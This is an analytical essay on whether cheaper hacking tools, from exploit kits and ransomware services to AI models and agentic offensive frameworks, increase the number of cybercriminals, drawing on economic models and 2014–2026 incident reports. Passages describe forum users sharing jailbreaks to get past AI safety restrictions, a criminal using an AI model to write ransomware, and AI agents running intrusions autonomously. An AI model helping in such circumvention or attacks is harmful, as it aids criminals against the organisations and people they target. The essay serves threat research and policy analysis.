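The supply of vulnerable browsers probably explains much of the difference. Most kits relied on flaws in a few browser plug-ins. In May 2014, Java accounted for 93% of the signs of web-based compromise that Cisco recorded. Chrome stopped supporting the Java plug-in in 2015, which left kits more dependent on Flash. Browsers then gradually restricted Flash, and Adobe ended support for it at the end of 2020. Automatic updates also shortened the time an exploit remained useful. All kits faced these problems, so customers could not avoid them by switching kits.

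The closures, and perhaps fear of arrest, explain the 96% fall in traffic over about ten weeks better than safer browsers do. People replace and update their software over months and years, which is too slow to cause such a sudden fall. Safer browsers do help explain why new kits did not restore traffic to its earlier level.

Criminals could also deliver malware by e-mail. Proofpoint's *Bigger, Faster, More* found that malicious e-mail grew sharply in 2016 while exploit kits declined, and that the largest campaign of the fourth quarter was 6.7 times the size of the third quarter's largest. E-mail needs no exploit if the sender can persuade the recipient to open an attachment, so criminals who already had malware and a way to profit from it could use e-mail instead of a kit. The figures do not show how many of the senders had used kits before.

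### LockBit after February 2024

In February 2024, a police action called Operation Cronos took over LockBit's systems and tried to destroy its reputation among criminals. LockBit resurfaced a week later, as Vu and colleagues note, but it appealed less to affiliates, and by 2025 it had cut its joining fee sharply.

The total number of ransomware victims named in 2024 was still 5% higher than in 2023, according to the lower of the two available counts. If LockBit's affiliates, who carried out an estimated 25% of attacks, had all stopped in late February and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen by about a fifth. For it to rise by 5% without them, other groups would have needed about a third more victims than the year before.

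Some of that growth probably came from affiliates who changed services. They could break into networks for any developer, as the founder of The Gentlemen had done, or use LockBit's leaked builder on their own. Over the next year and a half, the number of active groups also rose, and the ten largest groups' share of victims fell.

These totals cannot show how many of LockBit's 194 affiliates moved, retired or were replaced by newcomers. Counting each group would require tracing individuals between services, and affiliates often change names when they move. The number of named victims may have grown partly because more victims refused to pay.

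Ransom payments fell by about $360 million in 2024. LockBit and its affiliates had been taking in roughly $100 million a year, so even the loss of all that income would account for less than a third of the decline.

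## Why did easier tools not multiply attackers in proportion?

LockBit gave its affiliates working ransomware, a leak site and a payment system, yet up to 114 of the 194 apparently never made any money. Someone who attacks for money needs victims, servers, a way to collect the proceeds, some protection from the police and partners who won't cheat. The threshold argument omits these requirements and treats everyone who is willing and skilled enough as a potential attacker.

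### What remains once the technical step is easy

However good their tool is, criminals must spend money or effort every month to find victims, whether they buy visitors for an exploit kit or access to companies' networks. Their servers also need constant attention, since exploit kits' domains typically lasted only hours. Criminals can pay a supplier to do this work, but they then depend on that supplier, as Blackhole's customers found when police arrested its author.

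Criminals also have to trust each other without contracts or courts. The founder of The Gentlemen, for example, left an earlier service over unpaid commission. The business has grown despite this distrust, and Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry in which coders, managers and street criminals meet in online markets and some groups resemble firms. But strangers find it harder to join such groups than people with a reputation do.

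Newcomers can buy some of what they lack, but they can't carry out an attack if any required part is still missing. In *Plug and Prey?*, Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) studied which parts of cybercrime were for sale on anonymous online markets. They expected outsourcing to lower the barriers for aspiring criminals, but found that the supply was patchier than earlier researchers had assumed.

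### Six stages of a criminal business

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. They ask what has to exist before a crime can start, what keeps people out, how the crime can grow, what holds that growth back, why defenders fail to stop it, and what finally limits its size. The table applies these six stages to an invented newcomer, Sam, who rents an exploit kit to steal bank passwords.

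| Stage | Sam's situation | What the rented kit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Online banking, unpatched browsers and criminal forums already exist | Nothing |
| Barriers to entry | Sam needs exploits, a server, some money and a seller who will deal with a stranger | Sam no longer has to write exploits or run a server |
| Pathways to scale | Sam can buy more visitors | The same kit can infect many more computers |
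| Bottlenecks | Sam knows only two money mules to pass on the stolen money | Nothing |
| Weak defence | The victims live abroad and their losses are small, so the police do not investigate | Very little |
| Saturation | Other criminals infect the same computers, and banks learn to block the transfers | Rivals can rent the kit too, so this happens sooner |

Suppose Sam spends $800 on renting a kit and buying visitors, and gets 9,000 infected computers, roughly what Blackhole offered. If 1% of those computers yield a useful bank log-in, Sam has 90. Sam has two mules, and each can pass on two transfers of $1,000 before the bank steps in. Sam therefore collects $4,000 from four accounts, before paying the mules, and can't use the other 86. Twice as many visitors would bring in 180 log-ins, but Sam would still collect $4,000 with the same two mules.

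Sam could recruit more mules, but that takes money and contacts. A post by the *Silicon den* team on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, points out that criminals cannot raise money from investors and have to pay for growth out of profits. It compares this to running a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A reader objected that many ordinary businesses once started that way, and that rented servers have made it cheap to start again after a seizure. Both points are fair, but cheap servers would not help Sam, who is short of mules.

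### Attackers who avoid new work

Established attackers may also have little use for a new tool. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, assume that building or adopting a new exploit has a large upfront cost, while reusing an old one costs almost nothing. Attackers seeking the most profit will therefore keep the old exploit until it stops earning enough. The model covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of similar computers, not specialists who pursue a few valuable targets.

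The number of computers that an exploit can still infect after time *t* is

*N(t)* = *N* × *θ* × e^(−*λt*)

where *N* is the number of computers, *θ* is the share that have the flaw at the start, and *λ* is the rate at which patches and other defences protect them. A simplified example shows why attackers wait. Suppose an old exploit works on 100,000 computers and *λ* is 0.1 a month. A new exploit for the same program would work on all 100,000, but at first the attacker gains nothing from it, because the old one reaches the same machines. After six months the old exploit has lost about 45,000 of them. If the new exploit costs as much as an attacker can earn from 50,000 computers, it becomes worthwhile after about seven months.

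Allodi and colleagues tested the model with Symantec's records from more than a million computers, followed for up to three years. The data included 1,573 different attack signatures. The two million signatures mentioned in the paper's title are actually 2,324,500 records of pairs of attacks, one following the other on the same computers. Each record gives the flaw that each attack targeted and the time between the two.

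In most pairs of attacks, both used the same flaw. A second attack was more likely to target a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days, and about 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. Attackers rarely used two different exploits against the same version of a program. The main exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7 for which the exploit code was nearly identical. This fits the model well, since the second exploit took almost no extra work to make.

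The finding helps explain why a newly public exploit can add little to the total number of attacks. Many of the people best placed to use it already have one that works. The finding also suggests that something other than a shortage of exploits kept most novices out, because old exploits stayed useful for years and were often cheap or free.

But Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not link attacks to individuals. If thousands of novices had arrived with old, pirated exploit kits, the records would also have shown the same exploits year after year. The researchers also consider two other explanations. One is that only a few people could write exploits, which seems hard to reconcile with the many sellers on underground markets. The other is that attackers struggled to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack, which would be another bottleneck. Their statistical model accounts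 for only about 13% of the variation in the number of computers attacked, so a good deal besides the cost of new exploits must matter.

Allodi and colleagues extracted the data in 2013. Automatic updates have since shortened the life of many exploits, so under the model attackers should now replace them sooner. The faster exploitation of 2025 and 2026 therefore fits the model, although the 800-day figure is probably out of date.

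### Why most vulnerable people escape attack

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asks why so many people with poor security come to no harm. The answer in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* is that attacking them would not pay. The argument has four premises:

1. The attackers want money, so their average gain has to exceed their average cost, including the cost of failed attempts.
2. An attack that takes effort for each victim pays only if the attacker can pick out profitable victims cheaply.
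3. An attack that reaches everyone at little extra cost avoids this problem, but few kinds of attack work that way, and those that do attract defenders and rivals.
4. Getting into an account or computer is usually much easier than turning it into money.

The second premise is the least obvious. Let *d* be the share of people who would be profitable to attack, and *T* the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to make money. When *d* is small, the attacker needs some visible sign that is about *T/d* times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If 1 person in 10,000 is profitable and 1 attack in 20 must succeed, *T/d* is 500.

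This standard is very hard to meet. Herley compares it with mammography, which detects about 94% of cancers and gives a false alarm for about 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of only 14.5. If an attacker had an equally good test for profitable victims, and a population of a million contained 100 of them, the test would pick out 94 of the 100 and about 65,000 other people. The attacker would have to attack nearly 700 people for each success. A tool that makes each attack easier reduces the effort wasted on failures, but it doesn't show which people are worth attacking.

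*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, gives a more everyday example. Someone's password may be their dog's name, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that wealth is concentrated among few people, so attackers who must spend effort on each victim do best to ignore nearly everyone and look for the rare victims with a lot to lose.

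Herley's main example for the fourth premise is bank fraud. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover a theft, so thieves need mules to turn the money into something irreversible, and each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Other ways of profiting were not much better. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 reportedly earned its owners $2.7 million. Criminals could sell infected computers in developed countries for about 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, someone who paid 6 to 9 cents per infection with Blackhole could have made a profit, which was impossible at the price of 0.15 cents in the advertisement Symantec found. But getting the higher prices required infecting computers in developed countries, where visitors probably cost more as well.

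In a summary of a talk, Herley adds that attackers compete for the same victims, which lowers each one's return. This competition limits how many people can keep attacking. Suppose, using invented figures, that one kind of fraud brings in $20 million a year and each attacker needs at least $20,000 to carry on, of which $5,000 pays for exploits and malware and $15,000 covers everything else, including the attacker's time. The fraud can support 1,000 attackers. If the tools become free, each attacker needs only $15,000, and the same $20 million supports about 1,330. The number of attackers grows by a third, even if the tools have made millions of people able to attack.

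Ransomware weakens this conclusion because it shows that attackers' total takings are not fixed. Herley mentioned ransomware only in passing, as something that worked best against people without good backups. Criminals then found that companies would pay large sums in cryptocurrency to recover their own files, which removed the need for money mules or a buyer for stolen data. Herley's constraints still applied, but far more attacks met them.

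The profit condition limits how many people can keep attacking, not how many try. A novice who has heard stories of easy money may attack for months at a loss before giving up. Herley's argument therefore allows for a burst of newcomers after a tool's release, as long as most soon leave. It also does not apply to people who attack for reasons other than money.

### Who bought cheap remote-control malware?

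Two remote-control programs, Blackshades and Imminent Monitor, came close to the pessimists' idea of a tool for everyone. Both let the user read a victim's files, record their keystrokes and watch them through their webcam. Blackshades typically cost $40, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney And FBI Assistant Director-In-Charge Announce Charges*). Imminent Monitor cost as little as $25, according to Eurojust's *International crackdown on RAT spyware* (2019).

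| | Blackshades | Imminent Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 2010 to 2014 | 2013 to 2019 |
| Buyers | At least several thousand | More than 14,500 |
| Victims, as estimated by police | Over 500,000 computers | Tens of thousands |
| Arrests announced at takedown | More than 90 | 13 |

Imminent Monitor had about 75 times as many buyers as LockBit had affiliates. If it had 50,000 victims, the average buyer had between three and four. Many buyers may have had none, and the harm to each victim may have ranged from a brief look at some files to months of spying. The Australian Federal Police's *The Rat Trap* notes that owning a licence was not a crime and that some uses were legal. Buyers still had to get the program onto someone's computer, usually by deceiving them.

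The Blackshades figures make it hard to argue that buyers simply lost interest in the tool. The business took in a little over $350,000, or about 9,000 sales at $40 each. With half a million infections, the average buyer infected more than 50 computers. The program included tools that sent malicious links to a victim's contacts, which probably accounts for some of the gap between buyers and infections. A few prolific users may also have been responsible for most of the infections. One customer, according to the charges, stole account details from more than 400 people, and another spied on dozens. The number of infected computers is also a poor measure of how much harm each buyer did.

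Few buyers were arrested. Police made 13 arrests over Imminent Monitor, fewer than one for every thousand buyers, though they said they had targeted some of the most prolific. For Blackshades, the figure was about one in a hundred. Arrests were too rare to have stopped most buyers from doing more, but the falls in booter attacks after court cases suggest that fear of arrest can deter people even when the risk is low.

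Australia had 201 buyers, and police there identified 44 Australian victims, according to ACCCE (2022), a police centre that works against child exploitation. The 44 are only the victims police could find, and buyers abroad may have targeted some of them. Of the 98 Australians who had paid through PayPal, 14 were subject to domestic violence orders, and 11 of those 14 had bought the program while the order was active or within two years of its issue.

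Most of the obstacles in this section don't apply to someone who wants to spy on a partner or former partner. They already know the victim, may be able to get at the computer in person, and don't need to make money, so a $25 program could give them nearly everything they lacked. Herley's argument cannot rule out a large increase in this kind of attack, and neither companies' incident reports nor ransom payments would reveal one.

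### A ceiling or a long delay?

The other obstacles described so far may limit the number of attackers only for a time. Novices who start with a cheap program may learn enough to attempt harder attacks later, so easier tools might increase the number after a delay too long for most of the available data to show. The alleged author of Imminent Monitor was 15 when he created it, and both of the Blackshades customers described in the charges were also using other malware, though they may have used it before they bought Blackshades.

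Tools also free skilled people for harder work, as ransomware services did for intruders. This produces more attacks rather than more attackers, unless the skilled people also train newcomers, as Conti did.

Even a large effect could stay hidden for years. Suppose there are 1,000 capable attackers and a new tool attracts 10,000 novices a year. 2% of each year's novices become capable after four years of practice, and 10% of those who do then give up each year. The tool adds no capable attackers for the first four years. By the end of the tenth year it has added about 940, nearly doubling the number, but by then few people would connect the increase with a tool released ten years earlier.

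The best way to tell a delay from a ceiling would be to follow individuals. Researchers could use seized customer records to identify people who bought a cheap tool in a given year, then look for them in later forum posts, court cases and affiliate lists. If tools train attackers, a steady share of each year's buyers should turn up in more serious crime several years later. If there is a ceiling, most buyers should quit, and the number of serious attackers should level off even as more people buy tools. Criminals change their names, so the study would miss some of those who progressed.

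Prices offer another test, because when many newcomers have tools but lack something else, the price of what they lack should rise. The Gentlemen's generous terms for affiliates suggest that people who can break into networks were scarce in 2025 and 2026. Basic log-ins do not seem to have been scarce, since the price of access to companies was falling. If novices were gradually becoming skilled intruders, ransomware services should eventually be able to offer affiliates less.

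A third test is what happened when cryptocurrency removed another obstacle, the need for mules in extortion, at a time when malware was already easy to obtain. If mules had been the only remaining obstacle, the number of attackers should have risen sharply. Ransom payments grew enormously, but the LockBit records suggest that only several hundred affiliates were working across all services around 2023. Nobody counted ransomware attackers before cryptocurrency, so the size of the increase is unknown. Still, several hundred is a small number for such a profitable crime, probably because affiliates still had to break into companies' networks. That is one of the tasks AI might make easier, and *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines how far cybercriminals have adopted AI tools.

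## Are AI models now bringing in less skilled attackers?

AI models can write code, find mistakes in it and, more recently, run hacking tools by themselves. Ransomware services still have to recruit people who can break into a company's network, and AI models could supply that skill. Novices seem to have gained little from them until the end of 2025. AI-assisted attacks rose markedly in autumn 2026, but the evidence so far suggests that this was mainly existing attackers doing more.

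### What forum users said up to the end of 2025

Hughes and colleagues studied CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having an AI write a program from a plain-language description. This gave them 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads into topics, and the researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

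The researchers drew 600 threads at random, half of them spread evenly across topics, and had an AI model pick out another 2,603 that seemed to be about vibe coding. The AI's selection was more detailed, but on its own it would have made vibe coding look far more common than it was. The AI also marked 106 threads as cases where someone had used AI to overcome a barrier, which is close to what we most want to know. But its detailed labels were almost always wrong, so the researchers did not rely on them.

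Forum users were very interested in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safety restrictions. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and complained that the chatbots' code didn't work without a lot of expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had used these chatbots successfully to learn or to make working tools. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

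Users who could already program found AI helpful, but mostly for writing ordinary software at work or as a hobby. They used it much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. Several warned that beginners would not know which part of a program had failed or how to ask the AI to fix it.

Hughes and colleagues give several reasons why novices gained so little. Ready-made scripts were already plentiful, and novices could use them without understanding them, so after three decades of commodity tools, a chatbot that wrote mediocre malware added little. Programming was also a small part of most cybercrime, which depends more on finding customers, running servers and getting the money out. And many newcomers wanted the company of other hackers, which a chatbot could not give them, as much as the knowledge.

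The restrictions that AI companies build into their models also helped keep novices out. Early on, users shared "jailbreaks", prompts that get around these restrictions. After late 2024, they complained that new jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to models they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working indefinitely, but at the time these models were slower, much less capable and demanding to run. The restrictions were always likely to keep out fewer novices as downloadable models improved.

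AI had made more difference to schemes that were already highly automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Even there, users described a lot of manual work, and profits that shrank as everyone adopted the same methods.

The forums in the study are open to anyone, so the data leave out closed groups and more professional criminals. Users who have found a profitable technique may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were giving people a real advantage, others would be selling tools and guides based on it, as they did with earlier techniques. This is a good argument against a large hidden trade in AI hacking tools, but a weaker one against the possibility that novices are learning privately from ordinary chatbots, since they wouldn't need to buy tools or post on forums.

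### Two criminals who relied on AI

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a criminal based in Britain who had used its model, Claude, to develop ransomware and then sold it on underground forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that without Claude the seller could not have written or fixed the ransomware's essential parts, such as the encryption and the code for evading security software.

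AI clearly replaced the skill of writing ransomware here, but criminals had hardly needed that skill since LockBit's builder leaked in 2022. The seller Anthropic described supplied only the software, so buyers still had to break into victims' networks themselves. The case is stronger evidence of a novice becoming a supplier than of anyone becoming an attacker. Forum data can miss cases like this because a seller has no reason to tell customers that an AI wrote the code.

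A case that Amazon described in February 2026 went much further. A Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. These devices control traffic in and out of an organisation's network. The attacker looked for devices whose log-in pages were open to the Internet and tried weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the devices themselves. The attacker used commercial AI models to help plan the attacks and write the scripts.

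Amazon considered the attacker's own technical skills limited, but in some networks the attacker stole password databases and went after backup servers, which is often a preparation for ransomware. Attempts mostly failed against targets that had installed their patches or closed the obvious ways in, and the attacker moved on to easier ones. AI had therefore let someone with modest skills carry out several stages of an attack, but only against poorly defended networks, which were so numerous that this limitation made little difference.

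The FortiGate case is the best example of what the pessimists feared, but like the Kournikova worm, it added very few attackers, perhaps only one.

### From chatbots to agents

Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that what separated low-risk from high-risk users was "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning roughly the ability to get AI agents and tools to work together throughout an attack.

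This seems to contradict the forum users who insisted that AI was useful only to skilled people. Both could be true if AI has made individual technical steps easy but beginners still get stuck when they try to combine them. We can't infer the number of attackers from the 832 accounts, because one person can open several accounts and Anthropic could ban only those it detected.

In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware in real attacks that used AI to change its behaviour while running. In February 2026, Google reported that AI was making attackers more productive at research, deception and malware development. By May, it described "industrial-scale" use. These threat intelligence reports cover what the most advanced users were doing, but contain little about how many people were doing it.

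Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, still associated the danger with skilled people at this stage. The Record quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" made large-scale exploitation more likely.

Hughes and colleagues then extended their study to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added about 77,000, or roughly 11,000 a month, up from about 2,600 a month. Interest in AI had evidently grown, although part of the increase could come from changes in which forums the study covered.

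From January 2026, forum users adopted Claude on a large scale, as the legitimate software industry was doing, but they used it overwhelmingly for general programming. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and others finished projects with AI but couldn't make money from them. Hughes and colleagues saw no evidence up to mid-2026 that AI had seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime. Their data end about two months before the rise that the NCSC reported.

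### Agentic offensive frameworks

An agentic offensive framework is software that lets an AI model run security tools against a target on its own. Developers built these frameworks for authorised testing, and several are free to download. In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, Sabin (2026) explains that the user supplies a target and an objective. AI agents then make a plan, look for weaknesses, test possible ways in, share what they find and try something else when an attempt fails.

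The frameworks therefore package the orchestration that Anthropic had identified as the difference between low-risk and high-risk users. They also handle breaking into a chosen organisation, a stage that exploit kits and ransomware services left to their customers. This makes them more likely than any chatbot to bring in novices. The user still has to set up the framework, connect it to an AI model, choose targets and make money from the access.

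On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available frameworks and cheap access to AI. Artex was the framework getting the most attention, and the NCSC named five others. The cheap AI access came either from capable open models, which anyone can download and run, or from illegal resellers of access to commercial models.

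The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reports that none of the weaknesses used in the attacks was new, and that good basic security would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. It describes the frameworks as faster and more thorough than human attackers, and cheap to run at scale. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, from the consultancy TrustedSec, similarly attributes their success to persistence and the number of attempts.

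The NCSC had predicted something like this in an earlier assessment of AI's effects up to 2027. It expected AI to help attackers exploit known flaws and increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest patches, but it made no definite forecast about the number of attackers.

The NCSC also said that the tools the agents ran gave attackers nothing a typical attacker would not already have. That doesn't rule out an influx of novices, who are less skilled than a typical attacker. A framework that can run fifty standard tools saves an experienced intruder time, but it also supplies the knowledge a novice would need to use them. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) says that such frameworks lower the skill threshold.

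### More attackers, or more attacks from each one?

Several reports from the autumn give some idea of how many attackers were behind the attacks. Sabin cites findings from the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) describes attacks with Cairn, another framework.

| Framework | When | Attackers | Organisations |
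|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn (Palo Alto Networks) | August to September 2026 | Chinese-speaking hackers | At least 19, in 25 operations |
| Cairn (Arghire) | Reported in October 2026 | At least three individuals or groups | More than 100 hacked |
| Artex (CrowdStrike) | 11 days in October 2026 | One group | More than 200 targeted |

The first two rows may partly describe the same attacks, and the last counts every organisation the group targeted, whether or not it got in. Even so, a handful of attackers targeted several hundred organisations. The group in the last row averaged about 18 new targets a day. By comparison, LockBit's 148 working affiliates built an average of 47 attacks each in about twenty months.

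A few attackers working at that speed could produce a large rise by themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 groups each target 20 organisations a month, 10,000 in total. If 25 of those groups adopt a framework and start targeting 200 organisations a month each, the total rises to 14,500, a 45% increase with no new attackers. At the old speed, 225 new groups would be needed to produce the same increase.

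Many of the known users also do not look like novices. CrowdStrike calls its Artex group Vapor Panda, using "Panda" for groups it links to China. According to Martin, the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. Google found Cairn in an intrusion into the American aerospace sector. But investigators pay most attention to serious attacks on important targets, so a teenager who used Artex against a small shop would probably not appear in these reports.

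In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) of the security company NorForge came closest to counting Cairn's users by searching for control panels left open to the Internet. More than 20 seemed to belong to malicious users. The true number must be higher, because careful users would have hidden their panels, although one person could also run several. The count is close to the 33 groups of control servers that researchers found in the five months after Mirai's code leaked, but far below the thousands of people who paid for booters.

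NorForge found that a considerable number of apparently legitimate security testers had also left their control panels open, putting their clients at risk. So although this looks like a beginner's mistake, much like the mistakes in programs based on Hidden Tear, it evidently doesn't show that these 20 or more users were novices.

Google's September report came out on the 8th, so it describes the period before the rise. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, Google found attackers moving from simple prompts to agents and stealing access to paid AI services. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, emphasises attackers with fewer resources. But attackers with few resources may still be skilled. A competent criminal who works alone has always lacked the staff of an intelligence agency,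 and a framework partly makes up for that.

Stolen access to AI may also limit how much newcomers benefit. Running agents around the clock costs money. Sabin reports that, according to Amazon, attackers used Artex to steal log-ins for AI models and then used the stolen accounts to run further attacks. An attacker who has already broken in once can therefore use stolen access for the next attack, whereas a newcomer first has to find a cheap model or a reseller. Cheap open models make this a modest obstacle, probably a smaller one than making money from a break-in.

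That last problem also appears in actual attacks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some AI-driven attacks caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold for further work by agents or people. A novice with a foothold in a company's network has got further than most novices ever have, but still has to steal something valuable or extort a payment.

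### Were defenders just noticing more?

The NCSC said that attacks with these frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. Their use can therefore raise the number of detected attacks even if attempts don't increase. Suppose attackers make 900 attempts a month and defenders detect 20% of them, or 180. If attackers then use frameworks for a third of their attempts, and defenders detect 60% of those, defenders will detect 180 framework attempts and 120 of the 600 manual ones. Detected attacks rise by two thirds to 300, although attackers still make 900 attempts.

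The NCSC also reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks but did not report a rise in attacks overall. If existing attackers replaced manual work with Artex, AI-assisted attacks would go up and other attacks would go down. The agency published no monthly figures for either type, so we can't tell from its statement whether attackers switched methods or the total number of attacks grew.

Some evidence suggests that the total grew as well. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that the company was seeing "more active attacks than ever". John Hultquist of Google said that firms that help victims recover were at capacity and that some were turning cases away. Both work for companies that sell such help, but a firm that refuses paying customers is presumably very busy. Relabelling ordinary attacks would not create more work, though noisier attacks might, because more victims would notice them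 and call for help.

Ransomware figures don't yet show the rise. The number of victims named on leak sites fell by about a fifth from August to September 2026, when the increase the NCSC reported began. This is weak evidence against growth, since gangs often name victims weeks after breaking in and many AI-assisted attacks may not have involved ransomware. Data for the last quarter of 2026 should show whether the new break-ins are leading to extortion.

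Part of the reported rise is probably due to better detection and greater awareness, and much of the rest is probably due to each attacker launching more attacks. There are probably some new attackers too, because free frameworks and cheap models make it easy to try. But none of the autumn reports gives a number for them, or even describes a clear case of someone who could not have attacked a company before.

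### A step, a burst or the start of diffusion?

A step change in AI-assisted attacks is quite possible, but less than three months of unpublished data cannot establish one. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, suggests a sudden change by stating in its title that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns* (Geller, 2026) reports a similar warning. In the interrupted time series model, however, a jump in September and a steep climb from September would look much the same by late November. Several frameworks also spread during the same period, so there is no single release date to test.

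The order of events looks more like the start of a wider spread. Attackers used AI first for advice and writing, then in malware, and then through agents. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) says that in September "forward leaning adversaries" were only beginning to use agents. By November, the known users included criminals, state-sponsored groups and attackers with several different frameworks. New tools often spread from a few capable users to many ordinary ones, and if that happens here, most novice attackers have yet to appear. But the same reports would fit a tool that spreads quickly among a few hundred experienced attackers and then stops.

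A burst remains possible because the frameworks succeed against familiar weaknesses, and each victim that fixes them leaves fewer easy targets. AI-assisted attacks could therefore fall in 2027 even if the number of people making them kept growing, much as Mirai infections fell despite its many new operators. But new weaknesses appear all the time, and the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be better at avoiding detection.

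Withdrawing the frameworks is unlikely to end the rise. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the company discontinued the framework after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available. Cox (2026) reports in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that Artex's original author may also have taken it down, but spoke to several people still distributing it.

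In December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The "step change" in the title refers to what AI models can do, not to how many people use them to attack. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but considers it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

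Repeatedly counting separate operators would help more than counting more attacks. If NorForge searched for open Cairn panels the same way every month, a rise from 20 to several hundred would suggest that many new users were arriving, provided researchers could tell malicious panels from legitimate ones and group those with the same owner. They would then have to find out how many owners had attacked anyone before.

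## How far does the history carry over to open AI models?

Cheap open models helped make the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 possible. They are also called open-weight models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whether they will bring in many new attackers depends partly on how much they resemble the earlier hacking tools.

### Two arguments

The reassuring argument has three premises and a conclusion:

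1. Earlier tools also let novices use expertise they did not have.
2. The number of attackers did not leap when those tools appeared.
3. Open-weight models are tools of the same kind.
4. So the number of attackers should again grow gradually.

The alarming argument starts from what the earlier tools could not do:

1. Earlier tools covered one or two stages of an attack and went out of date, so novices still got stuck.
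2. A capable model can carry out many stages and adapt when something fails.
3. Anyone can run an open-weight model unsupervised, and nobody can take it back.
4. So the obstacles that kept novices out could fall together, and the number of attackers could jump.

Earlier tools clearly packaged expertise. It is less certain that the number of attackers never rose suddenly, because nobody counted them directly and the leak of Mirai's source code may have caused a small jump.

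Even if none of ten earlier tools had caused a sudden jump in the number of attackers, the next one still might. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8%. This assumes the next tool is no more unusual than the first ten.

The alarming argument is right that most earlier tools left novices with difficult work. Booters were the main exception, and they probably had far more customers than exploit kits did. This supports the idea that a tool attracts more people when it leaves them less to do. But booter attacks grew steadily for years, so even a tool that required no skill seems to have spread gradually.

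### How models differ from earlier tools

The table compares earlier tools with the open-weight models of late 2026.

| | Earlier tools | Open-weight models | Likely effect on the number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Usually one or two stages | Most technical stages, but unreliably | Faster growth |
| Upkeep | Someone had to supply new exploits | Can write new exploits from published fixes | Faster growth, less likely to fade |
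| Help when something fails | Forums, manuals and paid support | Immediate | Faster growth |
| Cost of running | Often nothing | Expensive hardware or rented access | Slower growth at first |
| Recall | Possible for services, not for leaked code | Impossible | Longer-lasting growth |
| Lasting safeguards | Almost none | Easy to remove | Little change from earlier tools, but faster growth than with closed models |
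| Value to defenders | Mostly finding and testing known flaws | Also finding new flaws, fixing them and analysing break-ins | Slower growth, after a delay |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a leading closed model (one that people can use only through its developer) from February up to step 11, then stalled. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

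Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but a novice who relied on it would still fail in most of these attacks.

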